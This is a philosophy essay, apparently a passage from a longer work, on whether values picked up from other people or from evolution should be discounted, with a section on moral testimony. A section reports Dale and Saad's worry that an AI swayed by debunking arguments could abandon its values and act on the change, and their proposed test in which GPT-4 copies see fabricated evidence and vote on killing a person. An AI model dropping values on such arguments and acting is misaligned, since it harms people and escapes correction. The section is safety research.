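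The formula is hard to use because nobody can count how often a community teaches correct values without already knowing which values are correct. People can observe only indirect evidence, such as whether the community lets critics speak, whether it has ever changed its mind after an argument, and whether newcomers accept the value after hearing the case for it or after marrying into a family that holds it.

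How much a group's agreement counts as evidence also depends on who has left the group. The philosopher Tim Mulgan gives an example that Kahane repeats. Professional philosophers overwhelmingly agree that pleasure isn't the only good, and they cite Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give its user any pleasant life he chose while he floated in a tank. Many undergraduates find this thought experiment unconvincing, but few of them go on to graduate school. If most people who disagree leave philosophy, agreement among those who remain is weak evidence, even if each of them reasoned honestly.

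### Does the argument also debunk itself?

People who believe in debunking arguments learned about them from others, quite possibly from teachers they admired at a good university, much as Cohen learned about the analytic/synthetic distinction. A well-known objection builds on this. Suppose a debunker says that nobody should hold a belief on a matter where people can coherently disagree and where the truth has no influence on what anyone comes to believe. People can coherently disagree about that principle, and its truth has no influence on who accepts it, so by its own standard nobody should believe it.

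The objection works against a principle that sweeping, but it doesn't justify the belief of the woman with the pill. Even if a philosopher showed her that every general theory of debunking fails its own test, she still shouldn't be sure about baobabs. The debunker needs a rule that discredits her belief without discrediting every belief.

Vavova looks for such a rule with a thought experiment. Volunteers watch a short video and then read data about pet therapy for elderly patients. One volunteer finds the data overwhelmingly convincing and takes home a puppy for her grandmother, even though her grandmother hates animals. She then learns by email that half of the volunteers saw hidden images that primed them to read the data in a particular way, and that everyone in that half ended up believing what the images suggested. The experimenters can't tell her which half she was in.

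She can't argue that because pet therapy works and she believes it works, she must have escaped the priming. The experimenter can dismiss the thought that somebody primed *him*, because he has no evidence that anyone did, so error is only a possibility for him rather than the one-in-two chance it is for her.

Suppose an unprimed reader becomes convinced with probability 0.8 if the therapy works and 0.4 if it doesn't, while a primed reader becomes convinced regardless. Before the email, her conviction favored the therapy working by two to one. After it, given an even chance that she was primed, the probability that she would be convinced is 0.9 if the therapy works and 0.7 if it doesn't, so her conviction favors the therapy by only nine to seven. If she started from even odds, her confidence should drop from about 67% to about 56%, which removes most of the support that reading the data gave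 her but leaves some of it.

Vavova concludes from this case that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments that led to it. She contrasts this rule with a stricter one, which requires people to revise a belief unless they have good independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. In terms of the formula, the strict rule requires Ana to prove that her community's ratio is above 1, while Vavova's requires her to revise only if she finds evidence that it is 1 or lower. The strict rule leads to general scepticism, because nobody can show that they aren't a brain in a vat without relying on some of their beliefs. Vavova's rule avoids this and isn't obviously self-defeating.

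Under Vavova's rule, Cohen has to revise his belief. He thought Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, and Oxford never persuaded him otherwise. Since the two schools teach opposite answers and at least one must be wrong, he has good reason to suspect that his is. If exactly one school is right and he can't say which without relying on his own view, Oxford was as likely to teach the distinction if it is unsound as if it is sound, so the ratio is 1. Cohen could reasonably have trusted Oxford if Harvard's leading critic of the distinction had been charismatic and Oxford's leading defender dull, because students tend to follow charismatic teachers. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have let Cohen keep his belief without any such difference between the schools. Cohen would only have to look at his arguments, find them good, and count his schooling as luck. Vavova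 replies that a person who learned that a hypnotist had made him believe that Portland is the capital of Maine could say the same thing. She is right that this isn't good enough, since anyone who learns about the hypnotist should give up the belief until he has checked an atlas.

Cohen might still hope that his question has more than one reasonable answer. Jurors can disagree about a verdict, and scientists about what killed the dinosaurs, without anyone being irrational. This is often plausible for values, since two sensible people can weigh loyalty and fairness differently. Vavova replies that bias or wishful thinking can make people fall short of their own standards, and that a suspicious origin can be a sign of this. If she is right, an origin still matters on questions with several reasonable answers, but only as evidence that the person reasoned badly by his own standards.

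Her rule is awkward for deep values because the more thoroughly a community shapes someone's outlook, the less the rule can require him to reconsider it. She imagines a Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. To evaluate the distinction independently, he would have to set aside everything he thinks, which would leave him nothing with which to find evidence of error, so the rule doesn't require him to revise. She regards this as the correct result. But it also means that a man whose sect supplied all his standards may not have to reconsider them, even though a man who picked up one odd opinion at college has to reconsider his.

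### Does the causal story do any work?

Roger White doubts that origins matter much in themselves. In White (2010), *You just believe that because*, he starts with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is both a cause of his belief and a good ground for it, so "you just believe that because" is not by itself a criticism. In Cohen's case, White thinks the worry should simply be that intelligent, well-informed philosophers disagree with Cohen, which Cohen could have learned without thinking about his own past.

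White considers a version of Cohen's case in which Harvard has no graduate students to disagree with him, but any it did have would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but argues that the worry is again about disagreement. Vavova answers with a case in which a dictator has brainwashed an entire population. Nobody dissents, but a citizen who discovers the brainwashing still loses his grounds for his beliefs.

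The dictator case seems to refute the claim that only disagreement matters, but White may be right about many ordinary cases. Ben has always known that clever people eat meat, so a reminder that he would too if he had other friends adds little. He would learn something new if he found out that his circle had quietly dropped the two members who argued back. That fact about how he formed his belief bears on whether he ever heard the best case against it.

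### What is special about indoctrination

In *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson (2016) invent a minister called Ernest to show what White's account leaves out. Ernest preaches in 1880s New York that votes for women would subvert God's plan. He once felt some sympathy for women's suffrage, after a radical aunt gave him a book by the feminist Margaret Fuller, but his seminary teachers scolded him for it, and his neighbours' approval strengthened his opposition. His aunt now tells him that he opposes the vote only because he grew up taking patriarchy for granted. If she merely reminded him that others disagree, he would say that he had already considered that, and his training would have taught him to discount them. She wants him to ask whether someone tampered with his ability to weigh their disagreement.

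Some writers identify indoctrination by its methods. Teachers who indoctrinate discourage questions, present belief as a matter of loyalty, and train pupils to trust those who agree and distrust those who don't. They make pupils proud of accepting the doctrine and ashamed of doubting it, and they repeat it far more than learning requires. Indoctrination comes in degrees. A closed religious school may use all of these methods, and a graduate department of like-minded scholars may use a few. A father who sternly forbids his toddler to touch the stove is not indoctrinating her, because she can't yet understand the reasons and his order doesn't stop her from understanding them later.

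DiPaolo and Simpson claim that indoctrination is "anti-reliable", so learning that a belief came from indoctrination should push a person towards thinking it false. They compare this to learning that a startling headline came from a satirical newspaper. They argue that people of every creed should accept this. A Christian, for example, will find that most of the world's indoctrinated people hold doctrines he rejects.

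This argument proves less than it is meant to. Suppose ten closed communities drill their children in ten rival creeds, exactly one of which is true. Nine in ten children end up with a false belief. But a child with no other evidence should have given each creed a one-in-ten chance to begin with, and learning which one her teachers drilled into her doesn't change that. The drilling is evidence neither for nor against the creed, whereas the satirical headline is evidence against its own claim. If communities drill children on both sides of a yes-or-no question, such as whether eating animals is wrong, the error rate isn't even high.

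DiPaolo and Simpson describe indoctrination as a method for getting people to believe what they would otherwise reject, which suggests a better argument for anti-reliability. Teachers have more need to forbid questions when the answers would embarrass them. Suppose a community would indoctrinate with probability 0.2 if its doctrine were correct and 0.4 if it were incorrect. A pupil who initially gave the doctrine a probability of one half should lower that to one third on learning that they were indoctrinated. Whether real communities behave like this is an empirical question, and some surely forbid questions about things that are true. DiPaolo and Simpson add that their main point would still hold if indoctrination were merely unreliable, though it would then call for a smaller revision.

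*Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* offers a rival definition of indoctrination, based on what people learn. A doctrine counts as indoctrination if it includes the rule that seriously considering the alternatives is wrong. This would be a problem for an extrapolation that relies on re-examination, because someone who holds such a doctrine might refuse, on principle, to hear the objections that the procedure is supposed to give him. Making him listen would already overrule one of his values.

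DiPaolo and Simpson would have people investigate whether they were indoctrinated by asking relatives what they remember, revisiting their old school, and comparing notes with someone from elsewhere. The philosopher Allen Buchanan grew up in a deeply racist community and left it at eighteen. He needed to live among other people to see that the outlook he had absorbed rested on false beliefs about natural differences between Black and white people, and he felt bitterly betrayed by the adults who had taught it to him. An extrapolation could give everyone the same opportunity to reexamine what they were taught, without anyone having to identify the bad upbringings beforehand.

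Many real cases will be less clear than Buchanan's. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning about a belief's origin rightly worries its holder but does not justify giving it up. The holder then has a reason to investigate. Schoenfield (2022), in *Deferring to Doubt*, observes that when people set a belief aside and see that they would not return to it from that position, they sometimes drop it and sometimes keep it. She rejects several proposals about when they should do each.

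### Debunking only the other side

In practice people seldom debunk their own values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that evolution undermines the case for egoism but not for universal benevolence, since natural selection would not obviously favor concern for strangers. Michael Huemer hopes that sociobiology will help people identify and correct for the biases evolution gave them. Singer has also made a cultural version of the argument, suggesting that people may hold their views on abortion and euthanasia because they grew up in a society that Christianity had dominated for two thousand years.

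Kahane thinks that this kind of selective debunking usually undermines more values than its users intend. Nietzsche would have called Singer's own utilitarianism a leftover of Christianity. And if impartial concern is just partial concern extended by reasoning, it inherits partial concern's defects. Kahane imagines a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A visitor objects that his backyard isn't special and that if he counts any grass he should count all of it, but if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement.

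Singer can reply that people grasp universal benevolence directly by reason, rather than by extending something else. That would answer the grass-counter objection, but the content of benevolence would still be open to evolutionary debunking. Someone who wants to benefit everyone needs a view about what benefits people, and natural selection can explain the belief that pleasure is good and pain bad about as easily as it can explain any belief. Kahane suspects that thoroughly removing evolved values would leave a view closer to Nietzsche's than to Singer's.

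Dale and Saad apply this problem to AI. They imagine an engineer who is deciding which values to build into a system. She has misleading evidence that evolutionary explanations debunk all of her own values, and it seems wrong for her to install them anyway. She might instead try to make the system follow whatever moral theory is true, but her preference for that target is also a value judgment, so the same argument applies to it. Dale and Saad think local debunking arguments are more plausible than global ones, and they favour a "parliamentary" approach, which gives several moral outlooks a share of influence.

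Selective debunking can avoid assuming its conclusion if both sides can recognize the bad influence without first agreeing about the value. Mulgan's point about philosophy students meets this condition, because people can count who drops out whatever they think of pleasure. The objection that Christianity shaped an opinion does not meet it, because a Christian will say that Christianity improved people's opinions. Both sides are more likely to recognize punishing questions and shutting out critics as bad influences, and a debunker who relies on these has to look for them on his own side as well.

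If Ana's parents gave her a sharp look the one time she asked why it was all right to eat the Sunday lamb, her belief that eating it is permissible is no less suspect than the objection she took from her friend.

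## Does the suspicion hold if there is no truth for values to match?

The belief pill gives its taker a reason for doubt because whether baobabs grow wild in Australia doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Table manners are different because people's attitudes determine what good manners are. A woman whose parents taught her that the fork goes on the left might have learned something else in another country, but this is no reason to suspect that she is wrong, since there is no further fact about forks that her upbringing could have missed. Dale and Saad use etiquette to explain why one might hope that a theory that bases value on attitudes would escape debunking.

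Many defenders of extrapolation, including idealizing subjectivists, think that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes. One of the best-known arguments for this kind of view starts from what causes people to hold the values they do.

### The Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street sets out the argument against realism about value, the view that some things are valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes. She begins with the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay help. Street thinks people build these considered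 judgments on more basic inclinations, and that they inherit the inclinations rather than the judgments themselves. Chimpanzees seem to share some of these inclinations.

A realist has to say how these pressures relate to the independent truths about value. If they are unrelated, selection has pushed people's values around much as wind and tide push a boat whose owner wants to reach Bermuda. The boat might get there, but only by luck, and most of people's value judgments are likewise probably mistaken. The realist may answer that reflection can correct them, as a compass and some steering would correct the boat's course. Street replies that people can test a value judgment only against their other value judgments, together with the facts. If nearly all of those are mistaken too, reflection only checks mistaken judgments against each other.

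If instead there is a relation, the realist needs what Street calls a tracking account, on which grasping truths about value helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. This is a scientific hypothesis, and its rival is the "adaptive link" account, on which parents who valued their children left more descendants simply because they looked after them, whether or not children are valuable. Street prefers the adaptive link account because it doesn't need independent truths and because nobody has explained how failing to notice such a truth could harm an animal, as failing to notice a fire can. It also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than one's own group. A realist who thinks this tendency is mistaken can't explain it by saying that our ancestors perceived its truth.

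Realists have defended both options. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking relation fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept the first option if a particular normative claim is true and the second if it is false. This may protect realism as a theory, but someone who wonders whether her own values match the truth still has to find out whether that claim is true.

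Street's own solution is to make value depend on people's attitudes, rather than the other way around. According to the constructivist view she uses as her example, Ana has a reason to avoid meat if she would judge that she does in reflective equilibrium. She starts from attitudes that came from selection, culture and everything else that shaped her, and what is valuable for her depends on which of them she would keep after weighing them against one another. On this view, it is no coincidence that broken bones are bad and that evolution led people to think so. Broken bones are bad because people evolved to mind them and would still mind them after weighing this attitude against the other things they care about. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," Street writes. People can still be mistaken about value. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would give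 up this judgment in reflective equilibrium.

### From natural selection to neighbours

Street says the same dilemma arises for any cause of people's values that meets two conditions. The cause must be so extensive that treating it as a distortion would lead to scepticism, and science must have a better explanation of its influence than that it tracks the truth about values. Social influence plausibly meets the first condition. The second looks harder to meet, because people sometimes adopt a value after examining it, as Ben's circle may have done after hearing from the friend who had worked on a farm.

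But her report would have tracked facts about pigs. To conclude that eating pigs is wrong, the circle also had to care about suffering, and we could explain why they cared by citing their parents and their evolved sympathies, without a further fact that suffering matters. So if Street is right, even careful cultural learning tracks only non-evaluative facts, and a realist should worry as much about Dev's starting point as about Ben's. A constructivist can accept either starting point unless it clashes with something else that person cares about.

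Constructivism also changes what it means for a community to be a reliable teacher. Suppose Ana's community teaches her that eating animals is wrong, and also teaches her to notice animals and feel tenderness for them. This makes her more likely to keep the judgment in reflective equilibrium. For a constructivist, the teaching is then part of what makes the judgment correct for her, as well as evidence about it. Unfortunately, a pill that gave someone a cruel value and enough supporting attitudes could make that value correct for them in the same way. Some philosophers accept consequences of this kind. Street cites David Lewis's remark that if people had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, it would have been true, in one good sense of the word, for them to call these things values.

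Dale and Saad doubt that attitude-based theories entirely escape debunking. One of their reasons is that constructivism is supposed to be true whatever anyone's attitudes are, so a debunker can ask whether evolution misled the people who believe it. Street anticipated this objection. She imagines an alien who values entirely different things from us but accepts constructivism because of the same arguments, which suggests that the arguments don't rely on our values. Her reply assumes that the alien shares our standards for what to believe, and she admits this is a complication, because she thinks the dilemma also extends to those standards.

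Another of their reasons matters more for Ben. They imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would lose that belief on reflection because of certain facts about evolution. Evidence for those facts is then evidence against her belief, by a standard that her own attitudes set. Social facts can work in the same way. If a fully informed Ben would drop his objection to meat because of how his circle came to it, then learning that history now should lower his confidence in it. On this view, the origin of his value matters only because of how knowing it would affect him.

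### Why improve the watch?

If the procedure makes its output right, it is unclear why it should improve people at all. The philosopher David Enoch raised this problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). People who want to know the time have good reason to charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If it did, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", even with a flat battery. Similarly, someone who believes in independent values has good reason to inform people before asking what matters. A subjectivist, who thinks things are good for people *because* they desire them, seems to have no such reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones.

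The obvious reason not to rely on actual desires is that they give absurd results, as when Fred asks for the box without the diamond. Enoch objects that a theory needs a better rationale than giving the answers its defenders wanted. Another possible reason is that people ordinarily trust their informed judgments more, but Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value. He concedes that his argument doesn't defeat subjectivists who openly set out to revise that assumption.

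David Sobel, who defends subjectivism about well-being, replies that the procedure does have an independent fact to get right, namely what the options are like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage she imagines and wants isn't available. Sobel compares idealization to a careful test of a woman's favourite ice cream. The testers might cleanse her palate between samples, vary the order and make sure that toothpaste hasn't spoiled the first taste. These steps give her a more accurate idea of the flavours without requiring the testers to have an opinion about which one she *should* prefer.

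This is a good reason to give people information. It extends fairly naturally from ice cream to Ana's objection to eating animals, although her concern is what happens to the sheep, not what eating lamb is like for her. But it does not obviously support the other improvements in CEV, such as making people more the people they wished they were. The philosopher Dale Dorsey, who also thinks that subjectivists should idealize, argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be. That matters here because showing someone an option accurately is different from deciding which of her attitudes should count.

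A filter for social influence does only the second job. Deleting Ben's objection because he got it from his friends would not give him a more accurate idea of a pig farm, and might make his idea less accurate if his friends are the reason he ever thought about pig farms. Someone who believes there is an independent truth for values to match can defend the filter by showing that social influence leads values away from that truth. If there is no such truth, the filter's defenders need a different reason to discount social influence.

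### What could still be wrong with a value caught from a crowd?

One complaint is that Ben would have picked up whatever value his friends had. This would be damaging if there were an independent truth about values, because that truth would have made no difference to what he came to think. It is much less damaging if there is no such truth. Someone who grew up in Leeds and loves the city would probably have loved Lyon if she had grown up there, but hardly anyone would tell her to care less about Leeds for that reason. Three other grounds for discounting don't require an independent truth.

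**False beliefs about one's own motives.** Ben may think he avoids meat for the animals' sake when he mostly wants to belong. Sobel's argument about inaccurate pictures of an option extends fairly easily to inaccurate pictures of oneself. But extrapolation can correct the mistake by working out what each of Ben's desires is for, without weakening any of them. Suppose his commitment has strength 10, of which 3 is concern for animals and 7 is a wish to fit in, and his liking for bacon has strength 6. While his friends are vegetarians, both parts of the commitment count against bacon, and he should skip it. If his friends go back to eating meat, the 7 no longer counts against bacon, and his liking for it outweighs the remaining 3. A discount on the whole commitment would wrongly reduce his concern for animals too.

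Clara may have made a similar mistake if she thinks the speaker's arguments convinced her when it was his voice. But she could be wrong about that and still care about animals for their own sake, in which case she is right about her motive. Ana is the least likely of the three to be deceived in this way, since she knows she is relying on her friend. If she is wrong about anything, it is probably how much her friend knows. Dev could be deceived too, since he may have followed his argument mainly to look clever.

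A commitment that came from social influence may conflict with other things the person values. If Ana also believes that people should make up their own minds about serious moral questions, she has her own reason to be dissatisfied with a view she took from a friend. Ben may despise people who follow the crowd, and Clara may distrust orators. Each of them could then want a discount for social influence, and a constructivist could consistently apply one, much as CEV would leave out desires that people don't want it to use.

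Conflict alone doesn't determine which value should give way. Clara's distrust of orators might have to give way to her new concern for animals, especially if she took the distrust from her father without much thought. And a value can conflict only with something else the person holds. If Ben's circle gave him all his standards, his values may fit together perfectly. A realist can say that they might all be wrong, but a constructivist has to say that Ben is making no mistake unless new facts would unsettle his values. This is a real problem for constructivism, and someone who can't accept it has some reason to return to realism, but would then have to face Street's dilemma.

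**The value is someone else's project.** A value that comes from other people can become a person's own if it engages her once she understands it. Railton wanted an account of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating", meaning that what is good for someone must connect with what she could care about. Sobel argues that this doesn't tie her good to what she wants now. Butter pecan ice cream can suit someone who has never thought of trying it, and it suits her just as well if a friend recommends it.

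This ground applies most clearly to Ana, depending on what she would do if her friend stopped objecting to meat. If Ana would start eating lamb the next day without another thought about sheep, she is committed to following her friend, and the objection to meat is the friend's. If she would argue back, the objection has become her own. Clara's commitment is suspect if she is only serving the speaker's campaign and would not care about it apart from him. Ben's circle may have no project for him to serve, so this ground may not apply to him. Even where it does apply, it is not always a reason for a discount. Many people knowingly devote years to a spouse's life's work, and an extrapolation that dropped this commitment because the project began with someone else would misrepresent what they care about.

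None of the three grounds justifies discounting a value just because it came from social influence. Applying them requires knowing what Ana, Ben and Clara now want and believe, and a value's history is useful mainly as evidence of that.

### Debunking and the choice of values for AI

Dale and Saad ask what follows from debunking arguments for the choice of values to build into AI systems. They distinguish four kinds of target:

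- Psychological targets describe states of mind, such as what people prefer or would prefer with full information.
- Procedural targets are the output of a procedure, such as a referendum.
- Direct normative targets use moral concepts, as in "act with compassion and wisdom".
- Indirect normative targets point to values without listing them, for example as whatever the true moral theory endorses.

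The kinds overlap, and what people would prefer if they reasoned well is both psychological and procedural, as value extrapolation usually is.

Dale and Saad argue that debunking matters whichever target developers choose. With a normative target, it can remove values, change their relative weights, or bring back moral views that had seemed too implausible to consider. With a psychological target, it matters if people want the system to take it into account, or want to defer to experts who do. With a procedural target, it can affect which procedure is fair and even whose preferences the procedure should include. For example, if debunked beliefs about outsiders had thoroughly shaped some people's preferences, the procedure might exclude those preferences. Excluding them would be much harsher than discounting a single value, because these people could lose their say about schools and parks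 as well as about outsiders.

They also warn that a system trained to respond to debunking arguments might take them too far. After learning to reject prejudice that comes from tribal instincts, it might also reject special concern for friends and family. It might even question its own values, since people helped choose them, often for reasons unconnected with truth. A rule against socially acquired values would be especially dangerous in such a system, because nearly all of its values would have come from other minds.

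For these reasons, Dale and Saad would rather have AI systems respond too little to debunking than too much. People can correct a powerful system later if it wrongly keeps a value, but perhaps not if it wrongly drops one and acts on the change. As a safeguard, they favour a parliament whose members are AI systems with different outlooks, rather than moral theories that divide a fixed weight. The parliament acts only if a large share of its members vote in favour, so an argument that misleads one member should usually lead to inaction.

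As an illustration, Dale and Saad suggest giving three copies of the language model GPT-4 different moral outlooks, such as utilitarianism, an ethics of duties and common-sense morality. Testers would show the copies fabricated evidence that the belief that early death is bad has an evolutionary origin unconnected with any moral truth. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. If action requires consensus, a single vote against would save the person. Dale and Saad report no results from this test. They acknowledge that the approach suits decisions where waiting is safe much better than it suits combat or motorway driving.

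Under a consensus rule, every member of the parliament would have to agree before it could delete Ana's, Ben's or Clara's objection to meat because of where that objection came from. The rule would protect their fondness for lamb equally. The parliament would also work less well if its members had learned from the same books, because a utilitarian and a believer in duties can share a prejudice that neither got from a moral theory.

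## Is a value worse for having been taken on someone's word?

Nobody thinks worse of a person for asking a friend when the last train leaves and acting on the answer. But many people feel that someone who settles a moral question this way has skipped something. The philosopher Alison Hills gave the standard example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor enjoys meat, realizes that eating it raises moral issues, and asks a trustworthy friend instead of thinking about them further. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her.

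Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, replaces the friend with a phone app. He happily lets Google Maps lead him to a restaurant, but he thinks something would be wrong with asking "Google Morals" whether to order the steak, even if everyone knew the app was reliable. Fear of bad advice therefore can't fully explain why asking seems wrong.

Howell counts a belief as deferential only if someone else's belief *sustains* it. If Ana's friend had explained her reasons and Ana had come to see their force, Ana's belief would have come from her friend but would no longer depend on her friend's word, so Ana would no longer be deferring. Howell also finds some kinds of deference odder than others. If Ana already believes that causing needless suffering is wrong and relies on her friend only for what sheep can feel, her deference is much like asking about trains.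 Howell is somewhat troubled by cases where the friend weighs Ana's own values for her, as a priest might for a parishioner torn between honesty and honouring his parents. He is most troubled by "foundational" deference, in which Ana had no concern for animals before and takes the concern itself on her friend's word.

### Knowledge without understanding

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, rejects two arguments that nobody can learn a moral truth just by hearing it from someone else. The first is that acting well may be a skill, like riding a bicycle, that nobody picks up from a description. This is partly right, since it takes practice to be kind without being patronizing, but one person can still tell another that she should be kind. The second is that people don't grasp a moral claim until they know the reasons for it. But people can understand the sentence "that remark was unkind" without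 knowing what was unkind about it.

Hills's own complaint is that Ana gets knowledge without understanding. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) compares this to knowing a physics formula without knowing why it adds a term instead of subtracting it. For Hills, understanding is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why eating animals is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. If a waiter offers oysters, which may not feel anything, Dev can work out whether his argument about suffering covers them, but Ana has to ask her friend.

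Hills adds that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Howell replies that once Ana believes eating meat is wrong, she can avoid meat *because it is wrong*, and her friend's word explains only how she came to believe it. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Hills, because Ana's reason for avoiding lamb still isn't anything about lambs.

Robert Hopkins's complaint is about what Ana is entitled to use rather than what she can know. On his view, as Hills reports it, people have a right to a moral belief only if they are aware of the reasons for it, and this is a moral requirement rather than a rule about evidence. The requirement can't apply to everyone, since both sides in the debate accept that small children may take their parents' word. Crisp defends the critics of moral testimony in *Moral testimony pessimism*, and says they are best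 understood as claiming that relying on it is bad in one respect, though it may still be the best thing to do overall.

Howell thinks a lack of understanding is only part of the problem with moral deference. He imagines Urkel, who reasons flawlessly from moral axioms but has no moral intuitions, so he must ask Google Morals which axioms to start from. Ursula is very bad at explaining herself but reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Urkel understands more, yet Ursula seems the better person. Howell concludes that a belief held through deference tends to be disconnected from the rest of someone's character. A person can learn on good authority that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and have no wish to hear it, and Ana might know that eating meat is wrong while feeling nothing for sheep.

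Hills answers that people can also "just see" that something is right without caring much about it, so testimony isn't the only source of isolated beliefs. She suggests that trusting a reliable person could be the first step towards a belief that fits with the rest of one's outlook.

### The case for asking a friend

In 1999, Karen Jones described a good candidate for moral deference. Peter opposes sexism but recognizes only blatant cases of it. When women he knows call a man sexist and Peter can't see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it.

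Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that cases like Peter's are ordinary. An engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's richer parents to pay more for the wedding. They ask a friend because they know which answer they are hoping for. A doctor whose patient is a friend might ask a colleague to read the X-ray for the same reason. Practice also matters, so someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to notice unfairness.

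Sliwa thinks the disturbing examples are disturbing for other reasons. Suppose a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth ruining his suit. He is alarming because he doesn't already know the answer, but since he doesn't, he is right to phone. If Eleanor is a self-conscious teenager who asks about eating meat because she wants to fit in, her problem is that she isn't trying to find out what is right.

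Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, makes the stronger claim that deference can be a duty. According to *Moral Deference*, a summary of the argument, people must minimize their risk of doing wrong when other things are equal, and sometimes they can do this only by deferring to an expert. Suppose Ana judges such cases correctly 70% of the time and her friend 90% of the time. Deferring cuts Ana's chance of error from 30% to 10%, so if she insists on deciding for herself for the sake of her own moral development, she triples the risk that she will wrong someone.

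Some philosophers reject the premise and hold that someone who eats meat while unsure whether it is wrong does wrong only if eating meat is wrong, and that taking the risk is not an additional wrong. But even they should admit that if Ana cares about not harming animals, she has a reason to prefer the smaller risk.

It is much harder to say where the seven and the nine come from. Sarah McGrath pressed this complaint in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). Anyone can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but Ana can check a moral adviser only by doing moral reasoning of her own. Suppose she and her friend compare their verdicts on a long list of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 63% of the questions (0.7 × 0.9) and both wrong on 3% (0.3 × 0.1), so they agree on 66%. They would agree exactly as often if Ana were right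 nine times in ten and her friend seven, so they can't work out from their record of agreement which of them should defer.

Sliwa replies that Ana can't check herself independently either, so McGrath's point gives her no reason to prefer her own judgment. That is correct, but it gives her no reason to prefer her friend's judgment either, and Enoch's argument needs the friend to be the better judge. Other evidence can provide a reason. Ana knows that she loves lamb and so has a motive to excuse eating it. She could also compare both their answers with an acquaintance's. If Ana is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, her friend on 90% and the acquaintance on 80%, the acquaintance will agree with Ana 62% of the time and with her friend 74% of the time, which suggests that the friend is the better judge. This comparison works only if all three do better than a coin toss and err independently,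 so it fails if the friend and the acquaintance took their views from the same person.

Sliwa herself doesn't defend Eleanor's belief about meat. She thinks that because intelligent, well-informed people disagree about this question, a generally reliable friend is not a reliable guide to it. A man who fears that his Monet is a fake can't settle the matter by picking one of two experts who disagree. Ana's friend may have been right nine times in ten on easier questions, about lies and promises. But Ana's own judgment is presumably worse on hard questions too. If her friend is right about them 60% of the time and Ana 55%, deferring still reduces Ana's risk of error, though only from 45% to 40%.

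Enoch's argument is also about what to do rather than what to believe. Howell distinguishes following advice from believing it. For example, he wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view about whether it looks best. Similarly, the risk of wrongdoing might be a good reason for Ana to skip the lamb even if she never decides whether eating it is wrong, but skipping it for that reason isn't enough to give her a commitment.

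### How people regard deference, and how readily they defer

Mogensen (2015), in *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity*, offers another explanation of why moral deference seems odd. Deferring seems to violate an ideal of authenticity that people are attached to and express in sayings like "be true to yourself". He doubts that the ideal survives scrutiny, so he takes his explanation to support trusting moral testimony.

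Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested the explanation on about 450 people in the United States. Each read one of two versions of a story in which Eleanor becomes a vegetarian after a friend tells her that eating meat is wrong. In one version she thinks it through first, and in the other she simply believes her friend. Participants rated how far Eleanor was being true to herself on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.82 when she thought it through and 2.50 when she simply believed her friend. They also felt less positive about her when she simply believed her friend (2.86 against 3.60), and the difference in perceived authenticity statistically accounted for most of that gap.

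A second experiment, with about 900 people, used a seven-point scale. Some participants read a version in which Eleanor wanted to know how to cook meat, and they felt equally positive about her whether she took her friend's word or looked into it herself (4.94 in both cases). When the question was moral, the figures were 4.11 if she deferred to her friend and 4.81 if she thought it through herself.

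These results fit Mogensen's explanation, but 4.11 is slightly above the neutral midpoint, so people were lukewarm about the deferring Eleanor rather than hostile. In the moral story, but not the cooking one, Eleanor asks her friend "rather than thinking further", so some participants may have marked her down for laziness. Brick also describes an earlier study by James Andow, whose participants were less willing to call a moral belief knowledge if it came from testimony than if it came from first-hand experience. They seemed to suspect more disagreement and deception in moral matters, which is closer to McGrath's worry than to Mogensen's.

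Whatever people think of deference, they do a lot of it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". This table gives the share who then judged that pushing the stranger was right:

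| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without one | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without one | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a large effect, but the researchers could not detect any effect from the argument for it. They suggest that people facing a dilemma are glad to have any way out.

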